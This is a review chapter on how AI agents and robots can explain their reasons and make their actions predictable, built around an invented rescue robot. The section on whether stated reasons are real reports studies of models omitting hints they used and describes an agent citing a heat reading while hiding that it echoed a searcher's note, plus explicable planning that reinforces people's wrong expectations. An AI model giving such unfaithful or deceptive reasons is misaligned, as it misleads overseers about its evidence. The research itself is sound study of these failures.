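One example is Fetch, a real robot that must tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it moves, or it may topple over. Someone who doesn't know this sees no point in tucking the arm. The robot's model and the person's model differ on three points: moving requires a tucked arm, moving requires a lowered torso, and tucking the arm also lowers the torso. Telling the person that moving requires a tucked arm is enough to make the robot's plan the best one in the person's model.

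The invented search shows what the method leaves out and why that can matter. The leader expects the robot to reach room 14 by the stairs, which would take three minutes, but it sets off along the west corridor, which takes five. The robot's model includes three facts that the leader's lacks: the stairs are blocked; firefighters have cleared rubble from the first half of the east corridor, which saves four minutes; and a jammed door in the second half adds two. The leader therefore thinks the east corridor takes eight minutes, while the robot estimates six. The table shows how many minutes the leader would expect each of the three routes to take after different corrections.

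| What the robot has told the leader | Stairs | West corridor | East corridor | Best route in the leader's model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 | 5 | 8 | Stairs |
| Stairs blocked | Impossible | 5 | 8 | West |
| Stairs blocked, rubble gone | Impossible | 5 | 4 | East |
| Stairs blocked, door jammed | Impossible | 5 | 10 | West |
| All three facts | Impossible | 5 | 6 | West |

The agent only needs to say that the stairs are blocked. That fact is enough to make the west corridor the best route in the leader's model, and neither of the other facts would be enough alone.

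To find this answer, the robot starts from its estimate of the leader's model, applies possible corrections one at a time and checks after each whether its plan has become the best. The number of possible combinations grows from eight with three differences to more than a million with twenty. Chakraborti and colleagues speed up the search by first trying differences that concern actions in the robot's plan or in the plan the person would expect. In this example, the robot would start with the west corridor and the stairs.

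Simpler methods do worse in this example. Chakraborti and colleagues describe a "plan patch", which lists only differences about actions in the robot's own plan. The leader and the robot agree about the west corridor, so the robot would say nothing. A "model patch" lists every difference, which is complete but contains two facts the leader doesn't currently need.

The third row of the table shows the weakness of the shortest answer. If a firefighter later mentions that the rubble is gone, the leader will think the east corridor takes four minutes and will wonder again what the robot is doing. Chakraborti and colleagues call an explanation monotonic if no further correction can undo it. Here the shortest monotonic explanation is "the stairs are blocked and a door in the east corridor is jammed". The jammed door is worth mentioning if the leader is likely to hear about the rubble from someone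 else, as search team leaders often do.

The method makes strong assumptions. Chakraborti and colleagues assume that the robot has the leader's model in the same form as its own, though they acknowledge that in practice it would have to learn this model. They also assume that the person can plan as well as the machine. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024), a later book on this approach, concedes that people aren't perfectly rational but reports that studies have found the explanations useful in many scenarios. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* objects to requiring optimal plans, since many useful plans are good but not the best possible. The 2017 evaluation can't settle these doubts because it measured how efficiently the algorithms found explanations and didn't test the explanations on people.

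The method also corrects only the person's model, never the robot's. If someone cleared the invented stairs two minutes ago, the leader is right and the robot is wrong, but the robot would still "correct" the leader. Chakraborti and colleagues allow for the person to dispute an explanation and have the robot's model changed instead, though their algorithms don't cover that conversation. Even when it is false, "the stairs are blocked" is a good reason to give because, unlike "west is the best route", it gives the leader a specific claim to check and dispute.

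### Kinds of reason in spacecraft

These methods produce different reasons for the same action, so the obvious next step is to compare them on people doing one task. Boyer, Robinson and colleagues (2026) took this approach in *Comprehensive Evaluation of Explanation Types in a Spaceflight-Relevant Human-Autonomy Teaming Task*, published online in *Human Factors* in June. They varied the type of explanation in a dynamic simulator and measured its effects on performance, workload, trust, situation awareness and preference. Measuring these together makes sense because an explanation that people like may not help them act, as the study of inferred goals found, and one that improves awareness may take too much effort to read.

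*Are Explanations Helpful Under Uncertainty?* describes a related experiment in which people diagnosed spacecraft faults with an AI agent's help. Participants received either basic or advanced explanations, and each session included both fairly clear and highly uncertain diagnoses. People did significantly worse on the uncertain cases, where the advanced explanations were particularly effective at improving performance. This is plausible, because a bare diagnosis is often enough when the evidence is clear, while an ambiguous case requires the person to weigh it. But the advanced explanations were more detailed than the basic ones, so their advantage may come from the amount of information rather than the kind of reason.

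Results are mixed across a wider range of systems. *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems*, a 2026 systematic review, found 20 papers on explainability, with an average sample of 285 people. Several reported that explanations increased trust and reliance, especially on complex visual tasks where heatmaps marked the parts of an image behind the AI's answer. Others reported more mental effort, slower work or no gain in trust. Designers can't use these results to rank the reasons an agent could give, because a heatmap is a very different kind of explanation from a sentence about a robot's goal, and more trust is harmful when it leads people to accept wrong advice.

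### Explaining where the agent goes wrong

The leader can't tell from the reason for one action how often reasons of that sort lead the agent to make mistakes. The invented robot's average of 80% could come from a rate of 90% in the plasterboard offices and only 60% in the concrete basement, where its microphone works badly.

Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Predictions*, tried to build an AI that could supply such information. Their 272 participants judged from a short table of facts, such as age, education and working hours, whether a person in California earned more than $80,000 a year. The AI helper was a statistical model that was right 80% of the time. The researchers trained a second model, a decision tree, to predict from the same facts whether the helper would be right. The tree sorted the people being judged into groups, and the researchers used the helper's accuracy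 in each group as its accuracy "for similar individuals".

Participants practised on 10 cases and then judged 40 for a bonus, learning after each one whether they had been right. One group had no AI, while the other four saw an AI's predictions with different information about how much to trust them.

| What participants saw | Average share of correct answers |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| Prediction only | 79.0% |
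| Prediction, after being told the AI was right 80% of the time | 79.6% |
| Prediction and the AI's confidence in it | 82.5% |
| Prediction, overall accuracy and accuracy for similar people | 81.5% |

Only the last two groups did significantly better than the people without AI. The gain was small, at about 33 correct answers out of 40 compared with 31, but it put them slightly ahead of the AI itself, which got 32 right. The researchers had chosen the AI's eight errors so that the extra figure was low enough to serve as a warning in four of them and misleadingly high in the other four. Participants who saw either figure were less likely than those who saw only the prediction to accept the AI's wrong answer when the figure was low, and more likely to accept it when the figure was high.

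Behzad and colleagues conclude that showing the AI's strengths and weaknesses helped people calibrate their trust slightly better than showing its confidence. Their data support this only weakly, because the two groups didn't differ significantly in how often they followed the AI's errors, and the group that saw confidence figures scored a little higher. In addition, the group without AI took part in a separate batch, so participants weren't randomly assigned between it and the others.

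No participant in the experiment saw an explanation of a weakness. The decision tree could have supplied one, for instance that the helper often misjudges self-employed people. The researchers considered showing the tree or a path through it but decided that this could overwhelm people. Participants instead saw a percentage, from which they could learn to be careful but not what to look for. Perhaps for that reason, the groups did not differ in how well they felt they understood the AI. If an agent tells its leader "I detect voices poorly behind concrete" rather than "60% in this area," the leader can send someone to listen at the door instead of only hesitating.

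People can also learn about an agent's weaknesses before the work starts. In *Model Cards for AI Teammates*, Bowers, Agbeyibor and colleagues (2025) studied 60 people doing a fast surveillance task with an AI teammate, after some had read documentation about it, some had trained alongside it and some had had no preparation. The most valuable information included how the agent made decisions and what it did better or worse than a person. Both prepared groups developed sophisticated team strategies sooner than the unprepared one. Those who had read the documentation were quickest, but they became so cautious that they missed high scores. Bowers and colleagues recommend combining documentation with structured training and time to experiment. A written list of faults may sound more alarming to people who haven't yet seen how the agent performs.

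### Whether the stated reason is the real one

An agent's stated reason is useful only if the agent acted on it. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) uses Jacovi and Goldberg's definition, under which a faithful account "accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction". It distinguishes between unfaithful accounts that include something that played no part in the agent's reasoning and those that leave out something causally important for its answer.

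A faithful reason can still be false. If the hypothetical robot mistakes the sound of a dripping pipe for a voice, "I detected a voice near room 14" is the real reason for its mistaken proposal. The designer of an agent with written goals can get faithful reasons by taking them from the record that the program used to choose the action, but that record may be wrong about the agent's surroundings.

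Selecting causes makes faithfulness harder to judge. "The stairs are blocked" is enough to make the leader see the west corridor as the best route, but the robot's choice also depended on the jammed door. Without the jam, the east corridor would have taken four minutes and the robot would have gone that way. By the strict standard, the shortest explanation leaves out an important cause. The omission is reasonable because the leader already believed that the east corridor was slow, and the robot can still provide the missing fact if asked. An omission is more worrying when nobody, including the designer, can find out what is missing.

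A language-model agent usually has no separate record of goals and beliefs behind its words. It may write out step-by-step reasoning, called a chain of thought, before it acts, and then write a shorter justification for its teammates. The model generates both texts, and they may not match. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examines how much the faithfulness of the reasoning differs from that of the final answer in open-weight models.

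Researchers often test for omissions by asking a model the same question with and without a hint, such as a note suggesting one of the answers. If the hint changes the answer, they check whether the model's reasoning mentions it. *Lie to Me* (2026), which reviews this work, describes a study in which Cornish and Rogers gave 445 logic puzzles to DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from January 2025. The model acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time but reported fewer than 2% of helpful ones. *Lie to Me* takes this to suggest that disclosure depends partly on whether the model treats the hint as good or bad.

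An agent can mislead its team by giving reasons that leave out a hint it used. Suppose the invented robot ran on a language model, and a searcher wrote in the shared log that room 9 "feels likely". The robot proposes room 9 and cites a faint heat reading, but not the searcher's note. The leader seems to have two independent pieces of evidence, the searcher's hunch and the robot's judgement, when the robot may only be repeating the hunch.

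The percentages will not carry over to other agents. *Lie to Me* also describes a comparison in which three reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1, were substantially more faithful than models not trained to reason at length. But that comparison used only one kind of hint, testing whether the model would defer to a user's opinion on multiple-choice questions, and all three models are old by the standards of late 2026. The rest of a model's reasoning can still be useful when it omits something. Von Arx, Deng and colleagues argued in a 2025 post for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that a chain of thought may be highly informative even if it is unfaithful in this sense.

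### What designers can check

Designers can run the same kind of test on their own agent, using the decisions it will face at work. First, they can remove whatever the agent gave as its reason. If the robot says it chose room 14 because of a voice, the designer replays the situation without that recording. If the robot still proposes room 14, it didn't need the voice to make that choice. Designers can also change something the robot didn't mention, such as the searcher's note about room 9. If the proposal changes and the robot still doesn't mention the note, its stated reason leaves out a cause. A language model can give different answers to the same input, so the designer has to repeat each version enough times to tell a real effect from chance.

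Researchers can also alter the reasoning text itself. *Lie to Me* describes experiments on Anthropic's Claude models in which researchers cut the reasoning short, inserted mistakes into it or paraphrased it. If a model reaches the same conclusion despite a serious mistake inserted into its reasoning, it probably wasn't relying on that step. The review adds that faithfulness depends on the combination of model, task and reasoning structure. A good result on logic puzzles is therefore weak evidence that a model's reasoning will be faithful when it chooses rooms in a damaged building.

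Asking a model to be honest does not replace testing its behaviour. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* includes a prompt that defines faithfulness and tells the model to avoid both kinds of failure. But a model may write the same sentence whether it is following that instruction or only appearing to, and only a test of its behaviour can show which.

A designer can also give the agent a record like those in older designs. Mirsky and colleagues suggest combining a language model with an explicit representation of beliefs, goals and commitments. The language model proposes interpretations, and the representation stores the evidence for them, their uncertainty and how they have changed. They also suggest that interfaces keep links from claims to evidence, so that users can correct a premise and see how the conclusion changes. They warn that the system's guarantees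 depend on how accurately and completely the language model fills in the representation.

In the invented search, a planner could choose the route, and a language model could be used only to put the reason into words. Software could then reject any sentence that cites a fact missing from the planner's record. To catch omissions, the planner would have to run again with each fact removed in turn and mark the facts whose removal changes the route, which would be the blocked stairs and the jammed door.

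## Making the next action predictable

An agent can make its next action easier to predict by acting as its teammates already expect, or by announcing the action in advance. Acting as expected takes up none of their attention, but the agent may have to choose a slower route or a less efficient plan. Announcing leaves the agent free to choose the best plan, but someone has to read or hear the message, and the message has to stay true long enough to be useful.

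### Expected motion and revealing motion

In *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013) distinguished predictable motion from legible motion. Predictable motion is what an observer who knows the robot's goal would expect. Motion is legible if an observer who doesn't know the goal can infer it quickly and confidently. Their sense of "predictable" is narrower than the everyday one, which covers any action that people can anticipate, by whatever means.

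Both definitions assume that observers expect a robot to move efficiently. Write C[ξ] for the cost of a path ξ as the observer sees it, for example its length. The predictability score is highest for the cheapest path and falls steeply as the cost rises:

Predictability(ξ) = exp(−C[ξ])

The legibility score depends on what the observer believes partway through. Suppose the robot started at S and has reached Q, and write V<sub>G</sub>(Q) for the lowest possible cost of getting from Q to a goal G. The probability that the observer gives to G is then:

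P(G | path so far) ∝ exp(−C[S→Q] − V<sub>G</sub>(Q)) / exp(−V<sub>G</sub>(S)) × P(G)

P(G) is how likely the goal seemed before the robot moved. The fraction compares the cost of reaching G by way of the path so far with the lowest cost of reaching it from the start, so a goal seems likely if the robot is taking an efficient route to it. The legibility of a whole path is the average probability of the true goal G* over time, with a weight f(t) that favours early moments:

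Legibility(ξ) = ∫ P(G* | path up to t) f(t) dt / ∫ f(t) dt

A simple choice of weight is the time remaining, which gives the first half of the journey three quarters of the total.

Suppose the hypothetical search robot could be heading for room A or room B, and the leader thinks the two are equally likely. The best plan for reaching either room has a cost of 10. The table compares two ways the robot could use the first 4 units of cost.

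| First 4 units | Least cost left to A | Least cost left to B | Probability of A | Total cost of reaching A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Along the shared corridor | 6 | 6 | 0.50 | 10 |
| Veering towards A | 6.5 | 8.5 | 0.88 | 10.5 |

In the corridor, the robot is on the most efficient route to both rooms, so its movement gives the leader no clue about which one it is heading for. By veering, it gets 3.5 units closer to A but only 1.5 closer to B. The difference of 2 makes A about 7.4 times as likely as B (e² ≈ 7.4), a probability of 0.88. Veering also adds 0.5 units to the route, which cuts the predictability score by about 40%. These figures depend on how strictly the leader expects efficiency. If each unit counted half as much, the same detour would raise the probability of A to only 0.73.

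### Testing the formulas on observers

Dragan and Srinivasa (2014) tested these ideas in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*. They recruited 432 people online to watch videos of a moving dot, a two-armed robot called HERB or a person reaching towards one of two objects that stood close together. The dot, the robot and the person each had one path that scored higher on predictability and another that scored higher on legibility.

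To test predictability, the researchers told participants the goal, asked them to draw the path they expected, and then asked them to rate from 1 to 7 how well the video matched it. The more predictable paths scored 0.8 points higher on average. To test legibility, other participants stopped the video as soon as they thought they knew the goal. A wrong guess scored zero, and a right one scored more the earlier it came. The more legible paths averaged 6.75 and the more predictable ones 5.73, while random guessing would have averaged 2.5.

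These results support the distinction, but each difference explained only about 2% of the variation in scores. The predictability result also did not hold for HERB, whose legible path matched people's expectations at least as well as its direct one. The researchers count the human reach as a success, but the p-value they report for it, 0.28, is not significant and may be a misprint. To understand the HERB result, they asked five more people how they expected the robot to reach, and each imagined a different path. One thought it would move one joint at a time, and another thought it would grasp the bottle from above. The formulas depend on what the observer considers efficient, and people had no shared idea of what was efficient for an unfamiliar machine.

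Exaggerating a path makes it more legible only up to a point. In a second experiment, 297 people watched the dot follow one of seven paths, from the direct one to an extreme detour. Legibility rose up to the fourth path and then levelled off. The researchers then showed 90 people only the first half of a path. Those who saw the moderate detour were more confident of the right goal than those who saw the direct path or the extreme one. The extreme detour also made people more likely to believe the robot was heading for neither object. Dragan and Srinivasa therefore limit how inefficient a path can be when the robot chooses it for legibility.

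*Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (2025) still uses both definitions and the same legibility formula. In *Legible Robot Motion Planning*, Dragan (2015) moved from videos to a physical task that people shared with a robot, and reported that predictable and legible motion improved performance and made the collaboration more fluent. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025) cites later studies in which legible motion made people feel safer and more comfortable.

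Legible motion is more constrained in a building than on a tabletop. If the hypothetical robot is heading for the middle of three doors, veering to either side would suggest the wrong room, so its most legible path is the direct one. Dragan and Srinivasa also found that their method could move the robot closer to an obstacle than people would expect in order to reveal its goal. This is undesirable in a robot working beside firefighters.

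The robot also has several observers. A searcher in the corridor can see it turn, while the leader may see only a dot on a map that updates every few seconds. *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories* (2026) plans motion for more than one observer. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* extends legibility from motion to whole plans and accounts for what the person can observe. It also allows a looser aim, where the agent may only need to narrow the person's guesses to a set number of goals. For the leader, knowing that the robot is heading for one of two neighbouring rooms may be enough to keep people out of its way.

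### Plans that match expectations

Most people expect a hand or a robot to move in a fairly straight line. Nobody has an equally simple expectation about the order in which a robot should search rooms or deliver parcels. Kulkarni, Vadlamudi and colleagues (2016), in *Explicable Planning as Minimizing Distance from Expected Behavior*, therefore give the agent a model of what people think it can do and what they think each action costs. The agent uses this model to work out the plan they would expect, π<sub>H</sub>, and then looks for a plan π of its own that minimises

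c(π) + δ(π, π<sub>H</sub>)

where c is the plan's cost and δ is its distance from the expected plan. A plan chosen this way is called explicable.

It is difficult to measure the distance between the two plans as people would. Kulkarni and colleagues combined three measures, which compare the actions in each plan, how one action sets up the next, and the situations the plans pass through. Each misses something. For example, a car that changes lanes and then signals performs the same actions as one that signals first, so the first measure shows no difference, although any driver would notice one.

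To learn how the measures relate to people's judgements, the researchers showed 20 licensed drivers simulated manoeuvres by an autonomous car and asked them to mark each action as explicable or not. A statistical model learned to predict these marks, and the planner used its predictions to find more explicable plans. Ten people then judged the results on 13 new problems and rated the explicable plan above the plan chosen for efficiency alone every time. In six of the problems the two plans were equally efficient, so the planner only had to choose the right one. In the other seven the explicable plan was less efficient.

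A second test used a Fetch robot that delivered drinks and electronic devices in an office. Here the explicable plan had a higher cost in all eight problems. The lowest-cost plan put a drink and a device on the same tray, while the explicable plan made separate trips so that the drink couldn't spill on the device. The extra cost is hard to call a loss of efficiency, because observers had a good reason to expect separate trips and the robot's own costs seem to have left that reason out. When an agent's plan differs from what people expect, the agent's model may be the faulty one.

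The ratings also do not show that the plans were predictable. Participants judged actions after seeing them, and an action can look sensible in hindsight even if no one predicted it.

*Balancing Explicability and Explanation in Human-Aware Planning* (2017) treats explicable planning as an alternative to model reconciliation. The robot changes its plan to another that it can carry out, instead of correcting the person's model. In the invented search, the leader expected the robot to take the stairs, but they were blocked, so it could not do as expected. Suppose instead that rubble had only slowed the robot down, so that the stairs took seven minutes and the west corridor took five. The robot could take the stairs to avoid surprising the leader and arrive two minutes later, or it could take the corridor and say "rubble on the stairs". Speaking is clearly better when the radio works and the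 leader has a moment to listen. Kulkarni and colleagues think the case for explicable plans is strongest when explanations would overload people or no message can get through.

A person's expectations also change as the robot moves. *Generating Active Explicable Plans in Human-Robot Teaming* (2021) compares each action with what the person would expect in the current situation, rather than comparing the whole plan with the one they expected at the start. In the blocked-stairs example, the robot surprises the leader when it passes the stairs, but the leader then expects it to continue along the corridor. A robot that can send only one message should send it just before the surprising action.

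If the robot behaves explicably by always doing what the leader mistakenly expects, the leader never finds out about the mistake. This drawback does not appear in the plan. In the example, the leader might go on to send two people up the rubble-covered stairs. Kulkarni and colleagues mention the extreme case, in which an agent deceives people by reinforcing their wrong expectations.

### Announcing what comes next

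The National Academies committee says that for an AI system to be predictable, people need to know its planned actions, their likely consequences, whether it can cope with upcoming situations, and how uncertain all of this is. A robot's movements could not convey that much, so it has to announce most of it.

The simplest kind of display is a path drawn on a map. In the invented search, a line from the robot to room 14 would show the leader its destination and route whenever they chose to look. The line alone wouldn't show timing, but marks along it for each half minute would help the leader keep a stretcher team from meeting the robot in a narrow corridor. A plan preview goes further by listing the steps the agent intends to take. The robotics team of Johnson and colleagues found such previews much more useful once the operator could change the steps as well as see them in advance.

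A robot working close to someone's body has to tell them more than where it is moving. *CoRI* (2025) divides a useful announcement into the robot's overall intention, the notable features of its motion and what the person should do. A standard script such as "I'm moving towards your elbow" covers only part of this, because the person may also need to keep still or lift an arm. The invented robot's message to a stretcher team would likewise include an instruction, such as "wait at the door until I have passed".

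Spoken plans also raise the question of order. Robots usually recite their steps from first to last. Persiani and Hellström (2025), in *Informative Communication of Robot Plans*, object that this order takes no account of what the listener already knows. Their robot keeps an estimate of what the listener believes and chooses the announcement o with the greatest information gain:

Gain(o) = log P<sub>H</sub>(o | π<sub>R</sub>) − log E[P<sub>H</sub>(o | π)]

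P<sub>H</sub> stands for the robot's estimate of the listener's beliefs, π<sub>R</sub> for the robot's actual plan, and E for the average over the plans the listener thinks possible. An announcement is most valuable when it fits the robot's plan and few others.

Suppose the leader of the invented search thinks the robot is equally likely to be going to room 12, 13, 14 or 15. All four are along the west corridor, but only 14 and 15 are behind the fire door. If the robot is equally likely to mention any step of its plan, the gains, using base-2 logarithms, are as follows.

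| Announcement | Rooms still possible | Gain in bits |
|---|---|---|
| "I will take the west corridor" | 4 | 0 |
| "I will go through the fire door" | 2 | 1 |
| "I will enter room 14" | 1 | 2 |

A robot that recites its steps in order would start with the one from which the leader learns nothing new. Persiani and Hellström report that their method reveals the goal much faster than reciting a plan either forwards or backwards. But in their computer tests on six kinds of planning problem, its average advantage over reciting backwards had disappeared once the robot had named a tenth of its steps, usually one or two. A designer can therefore get most of the benefit by having the robot name its destination first.

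Naming the destination first suits a leader who is assigning rooms, but a firefighter about to meet the robot at a corner needs to know its next turn and may not care where it ends up. The formula also assumes that the robot has a good estimate of the listener's beliefs. It rules out false announcements, because an action missing from the robot's plan has a gain of minus infinity, but it only checks the plan as it stands when the robot speaks.

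### Forecasts, and how sure the agent is of them

An agent can forecast the outcomes of its actions as well as list its steps. If a robot says "I will have searched room 14 in four minutes and will then need to recharge" instead of "I will enter room 14", the leader can tell when it will be free. Selkowitz and colleagues tested the value of such forecasts in 2016 and 2017. According to Bhaskara's summary of the 2016 study, participants had better situation awareness when the display added the agent's reasoning and predicted outcomes, but not when it also showed the agent's uncertainty.

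The most obvious explanation is that participants had too much to read, and Bhaskara suggests that extra information may overwhelm operators. However, participants in the same study did not report a higher workload, which fits poorly with this explanation, although a rating of the whole task might miss a short burst of overload. The uncertainty may also have made the forecast less useful. A forecast that the robot will arrive in 60 to 150 seconds reflects the uncertainty better than "arrival in 90 seconds", but it makes it harder to say where the robot will be in a minute and a half.

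The two reviews that report these studies disagree about what raised trust. Bhaskara attributes the increase in the 2016 study to the agent's reasoning, while the National Academies committee says the predictions improved awareness, performance and trust in both studies. Both reviews report that adding uncertainty information did not increase trust further.

The committee cites other experiments in which uncertainty information improved performance, so agents should not hide their uncertainty as a rule. In one, by Mercado and colleagues, people became better at rejecting an agent's bad plans. Uncertainty information seems most useful to a person who can act on it. If the leader of the invented search has to decide whether to send a stretcher team to meet the robot, the range of arrival times matters because the team might have to wait in smoke. If nobody is waiting, a single estimated time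 is enough.

### When the agent changes

People also learn to predict an agent by working with it, even if it doesn't announce its actions. After an hour with the hypothetical robot, the leader may know that it finishes a floor before taking the stairs and that its proposals are poor in the basement. An update that changes the robot's behavior can suddenly make this knowledge wrong.

In *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (2019), Bansal and colleagues borrowed the term "backward compatibility" from software engineering. An update is compatible with users' experience if the new version is still right wherever the old one was. They pointed out that a more accurate version can make the team perform worse, because people go on trusting it in cases it now gets wrong.

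The invented search shows how this can happen. Over five hours the robot makes 150 proposals, 100 in the plasterboard offices and 50 in the concrete basement. The leader has learned to accept the office proposals and check the basement ones, and catches every mistake in the basement.

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Right in the offices (of 100) | 90 | 80 |
| Right in the basement (of 50) | 30 | 48 |
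| Overall accuracy | 80% | 85% |
| Mistakes that get past the leader | 10 | 20 |

The new robot is better overall, yet twice as many of its mistakes reach the team. At least 10 of the 120 proposals that used to be right are now wrong, and these account for the increase. The leader also wastes effort on basement proposals, which are now nearly always right. The leader could not learn any of this from an average accuracy figure in the release notes.

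Designers can look for such changes before they release an update by replaying recorded missions with both versions. They can list the cases where the proposals differ, pick out those where only the old version was right, and then fix them or tell users about them. At the least, nobody should update a robot during a search.

Retraining the users can be difficult. In early results from Dragan and Srinivasa, familiarity with a robot's way of moving helped when the motion was fairly natural, but had severe limits when it was less natural. The National Academies committee adds that training time may be short and that a system that keeps learning will put a lasting strain on people's mental models. It concludes that such systems need to show more of what they are doing to make up for what their users no longer know.

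Agents built on language models can change without an update that the user would notice. Lou and colleagues list the agent's memory as one cause, and it is a difficult one because memory is meant to help. An assistant that remembers its user's preferences may fit them better each week while behaving less and less as the user learned to expect in the first week.

### Agents that replan as they go

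A language-model agent can usually produce a tidy plan before it starts. The plan is a weaker guide than the invented robot's route, because the agent often revises it after reading a file, getting an error message or receiving an answer. Lou and colleagues therefore think that a person and an agent may agree at the outset and diverge later, even if neither misunderstood the plan. They call for ways to measure "projection congruence", meaning how closely the person's and the agent's expectations of the future match.

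They give no figures on how often people predict such agents correctly or how often the agents keep to their plans. Mirsky and colleagues likewise treat commitments and changes of plan as open problems. Experiments with simpler machines suggest how researchers could measure the accuracy of people's predictions. *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (2026) taught people the rules of two simulated robots, then asked them to predict the robots' actions in settings they hadn't seen. One robot was a taxi that delivered packages on a grid of twelve squares and was rewarded for passing recharge stations and penalised for driving through mud. Testing people on new settings matters because they may memorise old runs without learning the rule behind them.

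A language-model agent may act differently each time it faces the same situation, which limits how well anyone can predict it. Suppose an agent reaches the same point in ten runs, asks for permission in six and goes ahead without asking in four. The best possible guess is that it will ask, which is right 60% of the time. An observer who predicts correctly 55% of the time therefore understands the agent well, and no display of its habits could raise that score much. To make the agent more predictable, the designer would have to make it more consistent or have it announce its choice.

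Whether an agent keeps to its plan is easier to measure, since software can compare the announced steps with the actions in its log. Even a dependable agent will often depart from a long plan. If it has a 95% chance of carrying out each step as announced, and departures are independent, it will follow all of a five-step plan 77% of the time but all of a twenty-step plan only 36% of the time. Human teammates can therefore rely more on previews of the next few steps than on a complete plan written at the start.

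An agent should change its plan when it finds a faster route or learns that a file no longer exists, but the change can cause problems if teammates have already acted on the old plan. If the hypothetical search robot abandons room 14 after the leader has sent a stretcher team there, it needs to tell the leader at once. A change in the order of two empty rooms can wait for the next report. To tell these cases apart, the robot needs a record of which announcements other people are relying on. Mirsky and colleagues recommend that systems keep such a record of outstanding commitments alongside the state of the work, so that when a step fails, the system coordinates with the people affected rather than just calling the language model again.

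They also suggest letting users constrain an agent's choices without specifying every action. This makes the agent predictable in a different way, because people can know what it won't do even when they can't predict what it will do. A user may not know how a personal assistant will rearrange the week, but if the calendar software prevents it from canceling meetings without approval, the user knows it won't cancel Thursday's client meeting on its own. The software has to enforce the limit because a language model's stated plan not to cancel meetings may also change.

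## Choosing how much detail to show

Reasons, forecasts and plan previews all take time to read. Suppose the rescue leader in the invented search can spend 20 seconds of each two-minute cycle on the robot's messages and reads 4 words a second. The leader can then read 80 words per proposal. A complete log of the robot's sensor readings, route calculations and rejected options might be 600 words long, which would take 150 seconds to read. Even with no other duties, the leader could finish only 24 of the 30 logs that arrive each hour.

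Designers add items to a display one at a time, and almost any single item can seem worth including. A busy leader can therefore end up with a full log, even though few designers would choose to show one.

### How extra detail does harm

The most obvious harm is that reading takes time and attention from the task. While the leader reads about the robot, four searchers may be calling in. The 80 words are also a maximum, because the leader needs some of those 20 seconds to decide.

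Extra detail can also hide the one item that matters. Suppose a single line of the 600-word log warns that the voice near room 14 may have come from room 15. If that line could be anywhere in the log and the leader reads from the top, the chance of reaching it within 20 seconds is about 13%. Skimming covers more of the log, but people can look at something without taking it in. Inattentional blindness is the failure to notice something visible but unexpected during a demanding task. *Inattentional Blindness in Assembly Tasks* (Salazar, Capobianco and colleagues, 2025) describes it as well documented in laboratories but little studied in work such as manual assembly. It is only a rough guide to how people read logs, since they may well expect to find a warning.

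Ambiguity is different because even one short item can cause it. If the robot adds "audio recorded 70 seconds ago", the leader may not know whether that makes the voice less believable. A person who can't tell what an item means for the decision, and has no time to find out, may accept what the agent proposes. Shortening the explanation won't prevent this if the ambiguous item stays in.

### Reasons and one item too many

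*Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017), from the US Army Research Laboratory, reports two simulator experiments that provide the best-known evidence of harm from ambiguity. Sixty people, with an average age of 21, completed each experiment. They supervised a convoy of three vehicles (their own, a robot vehicle and a drone) through a town on three half-hour missions. A software agent, RoboLeader, proposed leaving the planned route 18 times, and 6 of these proposals were wrong. Participants could work out the right answer without the agent, using map icons and messages from a commander. At the same time, they had to spot threats in the vehicles' camera feeds, keep up with a message about every 30 seconds and answer questions that tested their situation awareness.

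The researchers randomly assigned 20 people to each of three versions of the agent. The first proposed a change of route without giving a reason. The second added the reason, such as a possible roadside bomb. The third also gave the age of the report behind the reason, such as one, four or six hours. Wright and colleagues intended the report's age to make people weigh the quality of the information.

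The table gives the average results for both experiments.

| Experiment and message | Wrong proposals accepted (of 6) | Right proposals rejected (of 12) | Correct decisions (of 18) | Seconds per decision | Threats spotted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, proposal only | 3.25 | 0.85 | 14.1 | 7.6 | 44.5 |
| First, with reason | 1.14 | 1.10 | 15.7 | 7.5 | 45.1 |
| First, with reason and age of report | 2.65 | 0.75 | 14.7 | 8.1 | 44.8 |
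| Second, proposal only | 1.00 | 3.75 | 13.2 | 10.9 | 45.3 |
| Second, with reason | 0.90 | 3.80 | 13.3 | 12.5 | 47.7 |
| Second, with reason and age of report | 1.50 | 3.10 | 13.4 | 12.5 | 40.3 |

In the first experiment, giving people reasons cut the number of wrong proposals they accepted by about two thirds. Also showing them the age of the report removed most of that gain. Both differences were significant. Wright and colleagues treat accepting wrong proposals as a sign of complacency, meaning that people go along with automation when they should question it. Of the eight people who accepted all six wrong proposals, six had received no reasons.

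The effect on overall performance was smaller because two thirds of the proposals were right anyway. The improvement in correct decisions from adding reasons just missed statistical significance, and the decline from adding the report's age was not significant.

The people who saw the age of the report don't seem to have been overloaded in the ordinary sense. They took about as long to decide as the others and spotted as many threats. Neither the workload questionnaire nor the eye measurements, which covered only 36 of the 60 people, showed a significant overall difference between the groups. On two of the questionnaire's six parts, the people who saw the report's age reported less time pressure and less frustration than those who saw reasons alone. However, neither part showed a difference across the three groups by the stricter standard the researchers set because they were testing six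 parts.

Their situation awareness was no worse either. They scored higher than the group given only reasons on questions about their surroundings, and predictions of the convoy's future tended to improve with each added level of detail. Comprehension scores did not differ. Wright and colleagues suspect that this group noticed more of their surroundings because they put less effort into the route decisions.

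Wright and colleagues think these participants accepted more wrong proposals because the messages were ambiguous. Someone who reads that a bomb report is six hours old still has to judge whether the bomb is likely to be there. But the researchers did not measure how ambiguous people found the messages. The time stamp may instead have made the agent look well informed, which would also fit the results. The group that saw it rated their trust in the agent at 62 on a scale from 12 to 84, compared with 54 for the group that saw only the reasons.

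If people didn't know what the report's age meant, the agent should tell them, for instance by saying that the report is probably out of date. But if the extra figure merely impressed them, explaining it might impress them more. An experiment could distinguish these possibilities by comparing a time stamp alone with a time stamp and a note on what it means.

### When people know more about the task

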